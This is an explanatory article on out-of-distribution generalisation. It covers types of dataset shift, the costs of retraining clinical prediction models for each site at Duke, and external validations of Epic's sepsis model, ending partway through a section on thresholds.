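# Out-of-distribution generalisation across deployment environments: the cost of retraining per site and the methods meant to avoid it

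## The problem of moving a trained model to a new site

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep working on data that differ statistically from its training data. An organisation needs this whenever it trains a model in some places and uses it in others, as when a hospital installs software developed on other hospitals' records or a wildlife survey moves its image classifier to new cameras. Without it, accuracy can fall sharply. The survey *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) cites a classifier that Torralba and Efros trained to recognise people in one collection of photographs. It was right 99.6% of the time on other pictures from that collection and 11.8% of the time on pictures from another.

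The obvious remedy is to retrain the model at every new site, which requires labelled data, validation and staff time. Domain generalisation is meant to avoid this work by training one model on data from several sites, so that it works at a new one without any data from there.

### Environments, risk and pooled training

An environment, or domain, is a source of data with its own probability distribution, such as one hospital, camera location or building. Environment $e$ has a distribution $P^e$ over pairs $(X, Y)$, where $X$ is the input (a scan, a set of blood values) and $Y$ is the label to predict (ill or healthy). A site is an environment where a model is used. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

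A predictor $f$ turns an input into a prediction, and a loss function $\ell$ measures how far the prediction lies from the true label. The risk of $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P^e}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right]$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is simply the error rate.

The plainest way to use data from $N$ environments is to put them together and look for the predictor with the smallest average loss. This is pooled training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it is the baseline for every other method. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, average the loss twice, first within each environment and then across environments. If environment $i$ supplies $n_i$ labelled examples, the average loss of $f$ on them is

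$$\hat R_i(f) = \frac{\ell(f(x_{i1}),\,y_{i1}) + \dots + \ell(f(x_{i n_i}),\,y_{i n_i})}{n_i}$$

and pooled training picks the predictor for which the mean of these averages is smallest:

$$\hat f_{\text{pool}} = \arg\min_f \; \frac{\hat R_1(f) + \dots + \hat R_N(f)}{N}$$

This version gives every environment equal weight, whereas pooling all the examples gives a large hospital more weight than a small one. The two versions are equivalent when every environment supplies the same number of examples. In both, the predictor does not receive the environment as an input.

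### Three kinds of shift, at two clinics

A joint distribution factors in two ways, $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$, and researchers sort shifts by which factor changes. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found the same names in use for different things and proposed fixed definitions. Stripped of some detail about cause and effect, they are:

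- Covariate shift, a shift in the inputs: $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same.
- Label shift, or prior probability shift, a shift in how frequent each label is: $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same.
- Concept shift, a shift in the relation between inputs and labels: $P(Y\mid X)$ changes and $P(X)$ stays the same.

An invented example shows which of these can cause errors in a model that made none where it was trained. Clinic A tests 1,000 patients for a disease by measuring a blood marker, which its laboratory reports as low, middle or high. The 900 patients with a low reading are healthy and the 100 with a high reading are ill. Nobody has a middle reading. A model trained on these patients outputs "ill" for a high reading and "healthy" for anything else, and it makes no errors. Clinic B, also with 1,000 patients, then adopts the model.

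| | Low reading | Middle reading | High reading | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 900, all healthy | none | 100, all ill | 0 |
| Clinic B in an outbreak (label shift) | 600, all healthy | none | 400, all ill | 0 |
| Clinic B with middle readings (covariate shift) | 700, all healthy | 200, all ill | 100, all ill | 200 |
| Clinic B with a stricter diagnosis (concept shift) | 900, all healthy | none | 100, of whom 40 ill | 60 |

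The outbreak does not make the model less accurate. Lipton, Wang and Smola prove the general rule in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). If ill patients' readings have the same distribution at both clinics, and healthy patients' readings do too, then a fixed model's outputs for each group also have the same distribution at both. A model that makes no errors on either group at the first clinic will therefore make none at the second, whatever the proportion of ill patients. The outbreak is also a covariate shift, because it changes the mix of readings but not what each reading indicates about illness. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that label shift and covariate shift can occur together when the input fully determines the label.

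A middle reading would have meant illness at clinic A too, so the relation between marker and disease is the same at both clinics. But no patient at clinic A had a middle reading, so the model's output for one was an accident of training. Covariate shift hurts a perfect model only through inputs that the training data did not cover.

Under the stricter diagnosis, clinic B counts a patient as ill only after a second test confirms it, and 60 of the 100 high readings now belong to patients labelled "healthy". The readings look the same as they did at clinic A, so nobody could detect the change without labels. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift the hardest of the three, and they consider the problem impossible to solve when both factors change at once.

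### AUROC and calibration

Label shift also does harm when a model makes errors, as real models do. Suppose the two clinics have no blood test and must go by whether a patient coughs. At both clinics, 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy patients cough. Clinic A has 100 ill patients in 1,000, and clinic B has 400 in 1,000. At clinic A, 170 people cough and 80 of them are ill, so a patient who coughs has a 47% chance of being ill. At clinic B, 380 people cough and 320 of them are ill, so the chance is 84%. A model trained at clinic A outputs 47% for a cough at either clinic, which is too low at clinic B.

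A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, 47% of the patients to whom it assigns a 47% probability of illness are ill. This model is calibrated at clinic A, but its probabilities are far too low at clinic B. A doctor who treats only patients with a predicted probability above 50% would treat nobody at either clinic, because no prediction is that high. At clinic A, treating nobody produces the fewest errors (100, against 110 for treating everyone who coughs). At clinic B, it leaves 400 ill people untreated, whereas treating everyone who coughs would reduce the errors to 140.

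AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well a model ranks people. It is the chance that a random ill patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In 72% of such pairs the ill patient coughs and the healthy one does not, and in another 26% the two tie, so the AUROC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. It is the same at both clinics because it does not depend on how common the disease is. An unchanged AUROC at a new hospital therefore means that the model ranks patients as well as before, but it does not show whether the probabilities or the alarm threshold are still right.

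### The formal problem

Let $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ be all the environments in which someone might use the model. Only a few of them supply training data. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, set out the two standard ways to say what a good predictor is. The average-case form assumes a probability distribution $\mathbb{Q}$ over environments, for instance over the hospitals that might buy the software:

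$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{e\sim \mathbb{Q}}\left[R^e(f)\right]$$

The worst-case form needs no such distribution:

$$\min_f \; \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

Average error and worst-case error across sites can favour different models. One model might have a 5% error rate at nine hospitals and 45% at a tenth, while another has 12% at all ten. The first has the better average (9%) and the second the better worst case. Eastwood and colleagues consider averages too forgiving and worst cases too cautious, so they propose minimising the level that a model's risk stays at or below with probability $\alpha$ over environments. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the first model is preferred, with 5% against 12%. At $\alpha = 1$ the method minimises the worst-case risk.

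Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), mostly uses the worst case because the distribution over environments, $\mathbb{Q}$, usually cannot be written down. Arjovsky concedes that the worst case depends only on the hardest hospital, so two models that tie there count as equal even if one is worse at an easier hospital. For the average case, Arjovsky concludes that pooled training is essentially the best anyone can do if future environments come from the same distribution as the training environments and nothing else is known about them.

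### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Without a restriction on how environments may differ, the worst-case problem has no useful solution. Suppose two possible clinics have identical inputs but opposite yes-or-no labels. Any predictor is wrong at one clinic on exactly the inputs it gets right at the other, so its two error rates add up to 100% and the larger is at least 50%. Random guessing would have an expected error rate of 50% at both. Data from a thousand other clinics would not help, because either of these two could still come next.

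*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) proves that generalisation can also be impossible in milder cases. The theorem covers linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary. Even if the relevant features determine the label in the same way everywhere, apart from some noise, generalisation is impossible when those features can take values at the new site that they never took in training. This is because two boundaries can both fit clinic A perfectly, while one groups clinic B's middle readings with the low ones and the other groups them with the high ones.

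So every method has to assume that something stays the same. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe the field, methods differ in which invariance they assume and in how they estimate it from the training environments. An example from Arjovsky's thesis shows what is at stake in the choice. Let $X_1$ be a random quantity with variance 1, and let

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = \beta_e Y + \text{noise}$$

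where both noise terms have variance 1 and $\beta_e$ differs between environments. $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is a consequence of it. Training data come from two environments, with $\beta_e = 10$ and $\beta_e = 20$. In the first of these, the best linear rule using $X_2$ alone has a mean squared error of about 0.01, while predicting $Y$ by $X_1$ has an error of 1. Anyone judging by the training data would choose $X_2$. At a site where $\beta_e = -200$, that rule's error is about 870 and the error of $X_1$ is still 1.

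$X_2$ is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training environments but fails or works differently elsewhere. The rule based on $X_1$ is an invariant predictor because its relation to the label is the same in every environment. Pooled training puts a large weight on $X_2$. The only sign in the data that $X_2$ is spurious is that its link to $Y$ differs between the two training environments. Invariant risk minimisation, covered in the section on coloured digits, is an attempt to use this difference in training.

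Using one model for every site also assumes that a single predictor can be best everywhere. Zhu and colleagues argue that this assumption holds for most of the image collections used to test methods, and that this explains why pooled training is so hard to beat there. The assumption can fail when $P(Y\mid X)$ varies, for example when groups of readers disagree about whether a sentence is offensive. It also fails at clinic B, where the diagnosis is stricter. When clinic B's patients are pooled with clinic A's, 140 of the 200 high readings belong to ill people, so the best shared model outputs "ill" for all high readings and makes 60 errors at clinic B. A model that also received the clinic's name would output "healthy" for clinic B's high readings and make 40 errors there.

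### Where the problem came from

The field began in 2011 with *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, in which Blanchard, Lee and Scott studied flow cytometry, a technique that measures physical and chemical properties of each of the many thousands of cells in a blood sample. Before a pathologist can look for leukaemia, someone has to separate the lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, from the rest. Laboratories did this by "gating", which meant drawing lines and polygons by hand on a series of scatter plots, for dozens of patients a day. They also keep old cases that experts have already gated, which could serve as training data. But the distribution of cells differs from patient to patient, for biological and technical reasons, so each patient is an environment. Only tendencies carry over between patients, such as a high level of the attribute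 CD45 in lymphocytes.

Their method gives the predictor both the cell in question and the whole unlabelled sample it came from, so it can classify the same measurements differently in different patients. They trained it on 10 people and tested it on 25 others. It misclassified 2.29% of cells, against 2.32% for pooled training. The difference is three cells in 10,000 on one small data set, and the low error of pooled training may be the more important result.

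*Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) credits Muandet and colleagues with introducing the term "domain generalisation" in 2013. The 2011 method uses the new patient's unlabelled cells when it makes predictions, but does not retrain on them. Most later work takes the term to require a predictor that receives one input at a time and has no other information about the new environment. Zhu and colleagues attribute this change largely to the field's shift towards images.

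### What data each approach may use

Several neighbouring approaches attack the same problem with more information from the new site.

| Approach | Labelled data from other environments | Unlabelled data from the new site | Labelled data from the new site | Training at the new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | yes | no | no | none |
| Domain adaptation | yes | yes, collected beforehand | usually none | yes |
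| Test-time adaptation | yes | only cases that arrive in use, singly or in small batches | no | small updates during use |
| Fine-tuning | yes, through the existing model | not needed | yes | continues from the existing model |
| Local training | no | not needed | yes | from the start |

Most domain adaptation methods have to run their training again for each new site, as Blanchard and colleagues noted in 2021, whereas a domain generalisation model can go straight into use. But adaptation can correct errors that a fixed model cannot. In the earlier example of coughing patients, clinic B has no labels, but it can count that 38% of its patients cough. If a share $\pi$ of them is ill, the share who cough must be $0.8\pi + 0.1(1-\pi)$, and setting this equal to 0.38 gives $\pi = 0.4$. The clinic can then raise the model's estimate of the probability that a coughing patient is ill from 47% to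 the correct 84%. The method of Lipton and colleagues extends this calculation to any number of classes, using the model's rates of right and wrong answers on the original training distribution.

The repair assumes label shift, and when that assumption is false, it fails and gives no sign of the error. At the clinic with the stricter diagnosis, the model outputs "ill" for 10% of patients, as it did at clinic A. The same calculation therefore gives an estimate of 10% ill and indicates no need for correction, although the true figure is 4%.

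Fine-tuning and local training can catch such a change because they use labels from the site itself, and those labels are the main expense. Domain generalisation does not remove this expense entirely, because a hospital that wants to know a model's error rate on its own patients still needs labels for some of them, even if the model never trains on them. A new site also has other costs, as the kidney-disease tool at Duke illustrates.

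## A kidney-disease tool at Duke and the cost of each new site

Chronic kidney disease usually causes no symptoms until its late stages, so many patients learn they have it only when they are close to needing dialysis. Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, set up a programme to find these patients earlier. According to Duke Health's *Population Health Management Program Helps Improve Kidney Care*, the team used measurements already in the electronic health record to rank 45,000 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, by their risk of kidney failure. Of these, 12,000 had at least moderate kidney disease, and nearly 2,000 were close to kidney failure. From June 2015, a group that included a pharmacist, a care manager and a database analyst met every week to review the charts of the patients at highest risk.

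Sendak, Balu and Schulman (2017), in *Barriers to Achieving Economies of Scale in Analysis of EHR Data*, put the cost of validating the tool and integrating it into clinical work at $217,138. They estimated that bringing it to every multihospital system in the country would cost $38.8 million, because each system would repeat the same development and validation. The national figure is about 179 times the local one, so it appears to be the Duke cost multiplied by the number of systems, assuming no savings at later ones.

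Sendak, Gulamali and Balu (2024), in *Comment on "The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending"*, still saw minimal efficiencies of scale seven years later, after putting more than 15 AI tools into use at Duke. The tenth hospital system could presumably copy some of the work of the first nine, but hospitals customise their record systems heavily, so someone has to convert the data at each one before the same model can run there.

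The group's later papers describe the two sums slightly differently. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning in Health Care*, round the first to $220,000 and say it covers development as well as validation and integration. The 2024 comment says the cost for all US hospitals would be nearly $40 million. At $220,000 each, that would pay for only about 180 of the country's several thousand hospitals, so the 2017 wording is more plausible.

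Training the model was probably a small part of the price. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, 2020) calls it a linear regression model, which a laptop can fit in seconds. Health Data Management's *Predictive modeling improves care, cuts costs for kidney patients* describes a more elaborate, Bayesian model that Duke built to predict the course of each patient's disease. In 2019, Sendak and colleagues gave the $220,000 as an example of how expensive and slow it is to turn raw health records into usable inputs.

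Some of the work begins after the model has produced its list of high-risk patients. Health Data Management reported that the model gave 1,100 of about 46,000 patients a risk above 15% of reaching end-stage kidney disease within five years. The team then removed more than half of them, some because they had moved away, leaving 413 for review. A hospital that adopted Duke's finished model would still have to clean its own list in this way.

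### Sepsis Watch and its 8,000 hours

Duke's next large project, Sepsis Watch, cost more. It is a deep-learning system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in the emergency department. The project began in April 2016 as a 12-month pilot and went live on November 5, 2018. Sendak puts the staff time at about 8,000 hours, roughly four years of full-time work for one person, not counting the many students and clinical fellows who took part. Staff time was the largest resource, and the computing ran on ordinary hardware.

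Clinicians first had to agree on what counted as sepsis, down to the time window and threshold for each measurement, so that software could find cases in the records. Engineers worked with Epic, the maker of Duke's record system, on a connection that delivered new patient data every five minutes. For three months before the launch, the system ran silently on live data, and the team found and corrected for changes in some data formats. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the alarm threshold, which the team set so that a single nurse would get at most four high-risk alerts an hour.

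In the last four weeks, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the nurses who would receive the alerts and the emergency doctors they would have to call, because the two groups had had little contact before. The team also trained the nurses and set up a committee to oversee the system. To save engineering time, it left out of the first live version the component that estimated values between measurements, which made the model slightly less accurate.

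A second project would need fewer than 8,000 hours, because part of that effort went into infrastructure that Duke now uses for other models. Sendak warns that hospitals without Duke's in-house skills may face additional costs. Neither figure from Duke measures what it would cost another hospital to adopt the finished product.

### Data, labels and compute

A hospital that wants to train its own model needs past records and labels for them. Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2021), in *A scalable approach for developing clinical risk prediction applications in different hospitals*, tried to make this routine. Most of them worked for Dedalus HealthCare, a maker of hospital software. They developed a model at one hospital, packed the whole procedure into a tool, and ran the tool at four German hospitals to train separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each. (They call this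 step "calibration", but it is local training and has nothing to do with calibrated probabilities.)

Each hospital has to export its records using fixed table and column names. The tool then prepares the data, trains the models, evaluates them and checks them against acceptance criteria. The sepsis models were each trained and tested on patients from the same hospital, and their AUROC averaged 0.88 on the day of admission and 0.95 at discharge across the four hospitals.

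Labels cost almost nothing per patient here, because the tool takes them from the diagnosis codes that hospitals already assign at discharge. Someone still has to list the codes that count as sepsis and remove information recorded after the illness began, since a model trained on it would learn to recognise sepsis that doctors had already found. Labels are much more expensive when an expert has to make each one, as with the pathologists' hand-drawn gates around blood cells in the 2011 study by Blanchard and colleagues.

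Sun and colleagues also show that a shared model creates extra work. If two hospitals use different codes for the same laboratory test, someone has to match the codes before a model from one hospital can use the other's data. A model trained locally can learn from whatever codes the hospital uses, so their tool does not require a common coding system. However, privacy rules can make local training harder, because they often restrict the use of a hospital's records for training.

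Compute is usually cheap by comparison. In *An Efficient Model Maintenance Approach for MLOps* (MLOps is the practice of running and maintaining machine-learning models in use), Majidi, Khomh and colleagues (2024) put the price of a ten-hour training run on a large Amazon cloud machine at $370. Duke's $217,138 would pay for nearly 590 such runs.

Majidi and colleagues still regard retraining as expensive, because companies do it often and some runs take much longer. They store old models and reuse them when the data resemble an earlier period. On five time-series datasets, this kept accuracy close to the best alternatives and cut computing time and cost to an eighth of what periodic retraining needs. It saved about 12% compared with retraining only after a detected change. Either saving would make little difference to the budget of a hospital that retrains once a year.

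### Approval and upkeep

A medical model may legally count as a device that needs approval. Sendak reports that Duke's team worked with regulatory officials to ensure that Sepsis Watch qualified as decision support rather than a diagnostic device. Clinicians had to weigh its output against other information, and the attending physician had to confirm each case before the patient went on the treatment list.

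If a model does count as a device, every version retrained for a hospital might need a new application. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Changes that follow an authorised plan need no new application. The FDA's December 2024 guidance allows for changes that differ between clinical sites as well as changes to every copy of the product. A manufacturer can therefore retrain a model for each site without a new application, provided that it stays within the plan's limits and each retrained version passes the plan's tests.

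Costs continue after launch. A new drug, a new order form in the record system or a new blood analyser in the laboratory can change the format of the data and cause errors, as Sendak and colleagues pointed out in 2019. For Sepsis Watch, Duke built one tool to monitor the connection to the record system and another to track daily and weekly averages of the model's inputs and outputs.

Retraining also becomes harder once doctors act on the predictions. Suppose the model warns of sepsis, the doctors treat the patient and no sepsis develops. The record looks the same as it would after a false alarm. A model retrained on such records learns to give low scores to the patients its warnings helped. So a hospital that trained its own model before the launch cannot simply retrain it the same way on newer data a few years later.

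### A model of when to retrain

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, weigh the cost of retraining against the cost of errors. They consider a single model whose data change over time. In each of $T$ periods, say months, the owner either retrains it at cost $c$ or keeps the latest version. The model makes $n$ predictions per period, and every wrong one costs $w$. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the expected error rate in period $t$ and the owner retrains $r$ times, the total cost is

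$$C = c\,r + w\,n\,(\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_T) = w\,n\,(\alpha\, r + \varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_T), \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{w\,n}$$

The ratio $\alpha$ is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction wrong for one period. If a hypothetical hospital makes 1,000 predictions a month, each error costs $20 and each retraining costs $10,000, then $\alpha = 0.5$, meaning that a retraining costs as much as half a month of wrong predictions. The retraining pays for itself if it lowers the error rate by 5 percentage points for more than ten months.

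The result depends heavily on which costs $c$ includes. Regol and colleagues count the staff who collect and clean data and who deploy the model, and they note that a new model brings a higher risk. If the hospital counted only a $370 training run, $\alpha$ would be 0.0185, and an improvement of 2 percentage points would seem to justify retraining within a month.

They also prove an upper limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. Let $L$ be the largest possible difference between the error rates of two successive models on the same data. The best schedule then has at most $T - \sqrt{\alpha/L}$ retrainings, and if this limit is below 1, the owner should never retrain. Suppose that retraining at the invented hospital costs $40,000, so that $\alpha = 2$, and that $L$ is 1 percentage point. Over 12 months the limit is $12 - \sqrt{200}$, which is negative, so the hospital should never retrain.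 Monthly retraining could lower the error rate by at most 1 point in the first month, 2 in the second and 12 in the last. Over the year these reductions add up to at most 0.78, which is less than the price of a single retraining, $\alpha = 2$.

In practice nobody knows the future error rates. Regol and colleagues forecast them with simple regressions on the records of earlier models, often only 10 to 20 of them, and account for the forecast's uncertainty. On seven data sets, two of them synthetic, their method had lower total costs than existing ones. The usual alternative is to retrain whenever a statistical test detects a shift. This leads to far too much retraining when retraining is expensive, because the test result doesn't depend on the price.

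### Break-even between local training and a shared model

A new site faces the same trade-off when it chooses between using an existing model as it is and paying for a local one. But most of the costs described so far arise in both cases. The Duke figure covers validation and integration, which even a model that transfers perfectly still needs. A shared model saves the cost of local data collection, labelling and training.

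Suppose $N$ sites adopt a tool. Let $A$ be what each site pays in either case, and $B$ what it pays for collecting training data, labelling them and training. A shared model has a one-off development cost $D$, beyond whatever the procedure for local training costs to develop. It also requires each site to convert its data to the model's codes, at cost $M$, and if it is less accurate than a local model, its extra errors cost each site $G$. The totals are

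$$C_{\text{local}} = N\,(A + B), \qquad C_{\text{shared}} = D + N\,(A + M + G)$$

and the shared model is cheaper when

$$N > \frac{D}{B - M - G}$$

provided that $B$ is larger than $M + G$. If it is not, the shared model never pays. $A$ has dropped out, so the $217,138 at Duke, however impressive, has no bearing on which approach is cheaper, except for any part of it that paid for development.

The amounts in the following example are invented, although the sum for validation and integration is close to Duke's.

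| Invented cost per site | Local training | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting past records for training | $25,000 | none |
| Labelling them | $54,000 | none |
| Training compute | $1,000 | none |
| Converting data to the shared model's codes | none | $20,000 |
| Validation and integration | $220,000 | $220,000 |
| Approval | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Upkeep over five years | $70,000 | $70,000 |
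| Total | $380,000 | $320,000 |

Suppose for now that the shared model costs $600,000 to develop and is as accurate as the local ones. Each site saves $60,000, so the two approaches break even at 10 sites. At 179 sites, local training costs $68.0 million and the shared model $57.9 million, a saving of 15%. However many sites join, the saving stays below 16%, because the remaining costs recur at every site. In 2019 Sendak and colleagues made the same point qualitatively, arguing that even a highly generalisable model cannot spread efficiently while each hospital has to invest so much in staff and technology.

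The break-even point depends heavily on the price of labels. If labels come free from diagnosis codes, as in the German hospitals, the saving per site falls to $6,000 and the development cost is recovered only after 100 sites. If experts have to label every case and labelling costs three times as much as in the table, four sites are enough. On cost alone, domain generalisation is therefore a better investment for scans and tissue slides than for predictions from health records.

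The example may understate the advantages of a shared model. One model should be cheaper for a manufacturer to maintain than 179 different ones, and a single application for approval should be simpler than a plan for retraining at every site. Some hospitals also have too few past cases to train their own model, however much they are willing to pay.

A shared model saves less if it makes more errors than local models would. Suppose each site makes 50,000 predictions over five years and a wrong one costs $50. If the shared model's error rate is 1 percentage point higher than a local model's, it makes 500 more errors per site, which cost $25,000, and the break-even point rises from 10 sites to 18. A difference of 2.4 points eliminates the saving. In medicine an error can easily cost more than $50, and at $120 per error a 1-point difference is enough to eliminate the saving. The choice therefore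 depends largely on how much accuracy local data add, which the section on chest X-rays and intensive care examines.

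## Sepsis prediction in US hospitals: one fixed model or one tuned per site

US hospitals use both fixed and locally tuned models to predict sepsis, so comparing their results gives a first idea of how much local data improve accuracy. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model has the same coefficients at every hospital, while each hospital can tune version 2 on its own records. Duke's Sepsis Watch is a fixed model, which its developers tested at a hospital group in Ohio. Version 1 did poorly at new hospitals and version 2 did much better. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from local tuning, because version 2 differs from version 1 in several other ways and Sepsis Watch also did well, apparently without any tuning.

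### Version 1: the same coefficients everywhere

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of a patient's data using fixed weights and converts it to a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on data from three sites.

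*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 for the model across 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. With alerts set at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 with sepsis. About 12% of flagged stays involved sepsis, compared with 7% of all stays.

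In a statement quoted by TechTarget, Epic replied that the study had ignored the tuning required before deployment and had chosen a threshold that flagged a large number of patients. A different threshold would have changed the number of alerts and missed cases but not the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Epic also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. They made up 7% of the patients with sepsis.

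In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh traced the gap to two of Epic's choices. Epic had counted every case billed as sepsis, although billing habits differ between hospitals and departments. It had also dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh thought the two sides had defined sepsis differently, not that Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. In effect, the Michigan team had introduced a concept shift, because the same patient record could now have a different label.

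A later outside evaluation by Cull and colleagues supports this explanation. It defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites the result.

Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by picking up that suspicion. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test that used only data from before patients received tests or treatment, in which the model did no better than chance. Dutta and colleagues report that the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Antibiotic orders are a risky input for a model that has to work at other hospitals, because their link to sepsis depends on how readily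 local doctors prescribe.

### Nine hospitals and a pooled estimate

Lyons and colleagues looked for reasons why version 1 did better at some hospitals than at others, using more than 800,000 patient encounters (visits or stays) at nine hospitals. As Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, it did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the results for each hospital, here in order of sepsis rate:

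| Hospital | C | I | G | H | F | D | E | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.0% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 7.7% | 8.2% | 12.0% | 12.1% |
| AUROC of version 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

A high sepsis rate cannot lower the AUROC by itself. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other conditions in sicker patients. That is plausible, but the link between the sepsis rate and AUROC rests mostly on hospitals A and B. It is weak among the other seven. Hospital E, for example, had more sepsis than hospital H but an AUROC 0.10 higher.

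Patel and colleagues pooled these nine results with two from Michigan, covering 922,754 encounters, and found an AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). None of the eleven results reached 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range. The results are not fully independent, because nine come from one study and the other two from a single health system. Still, they strongly suggest that the model did worse at new hospitals than its developer's figures implied.

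### Version 2: tuned on each hospital's records

Epic released version 2, a gradient-boosted tree model, in 2022. The model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Epic first developed it on data from three health systems and defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria. Under these criteria, a patient has sepsis when doctors suspect an infection, as shown by orders for cultures and antibiotics, and the patient's organ function worsens by a set amount. Software can work this out from the record, so labelling takes little work here too.

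Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, describe the local step as fine-tuning, but at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, it was closer to local training. Dutta and colleagues report that Epic fixed the model's design, inputs and training settings, and that the hospital group then matched the inputs to its own data and trained the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters.

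Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Georgia and MetroHealth in Ohio. All four had used version 1, and they tuned version 2 before switching to it. After the switch, version 2 triggered the alerts while version 1 kept calculating scores in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. They counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis.

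Version 2 had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1, and it was better at every site and every threshold. It also depended less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

The design favours version 2 because only its alerts reached the staff, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that make a patient count as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated accuracy. But they found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, so the effect was probably small compared with the gap between the versions.

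### Thresholds that do not transfer

To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues looked for the threshold at each one at which the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases before onset (its sensitivity). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who go on to have sepsis.

| Version 2 at 60% sensitivity | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
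| Score threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Patients without sepsis who are flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per sepsis case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

A hospital therefore cannot copy another's threshold. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, possibly far fewer. Emory would catch more than 60% with Michigan's threshold of 14, but it would also flag more patients who don't have sepsis. Neither hospital could detect the problem from the AUROC, which measures only how well the model ranks patients.

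Local tuning may itself contribute to the spread. Each hospital ends up with a slightly different model, and because the score is not a probability, a 30 at one hospital may not mean the same as a 30 at another. Patients also differ, even within one health system. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found that the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was 9 for all patients and 18 for those admitted through the emergency department. Epic suggests starting with 25 and leaves the final choice to each health system. A hospital needs its own labelled cases to make that choice.

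The PPV varies for another reason. If $p$ is the share of patients with sepsis, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the share of other patients who are flagged, then

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

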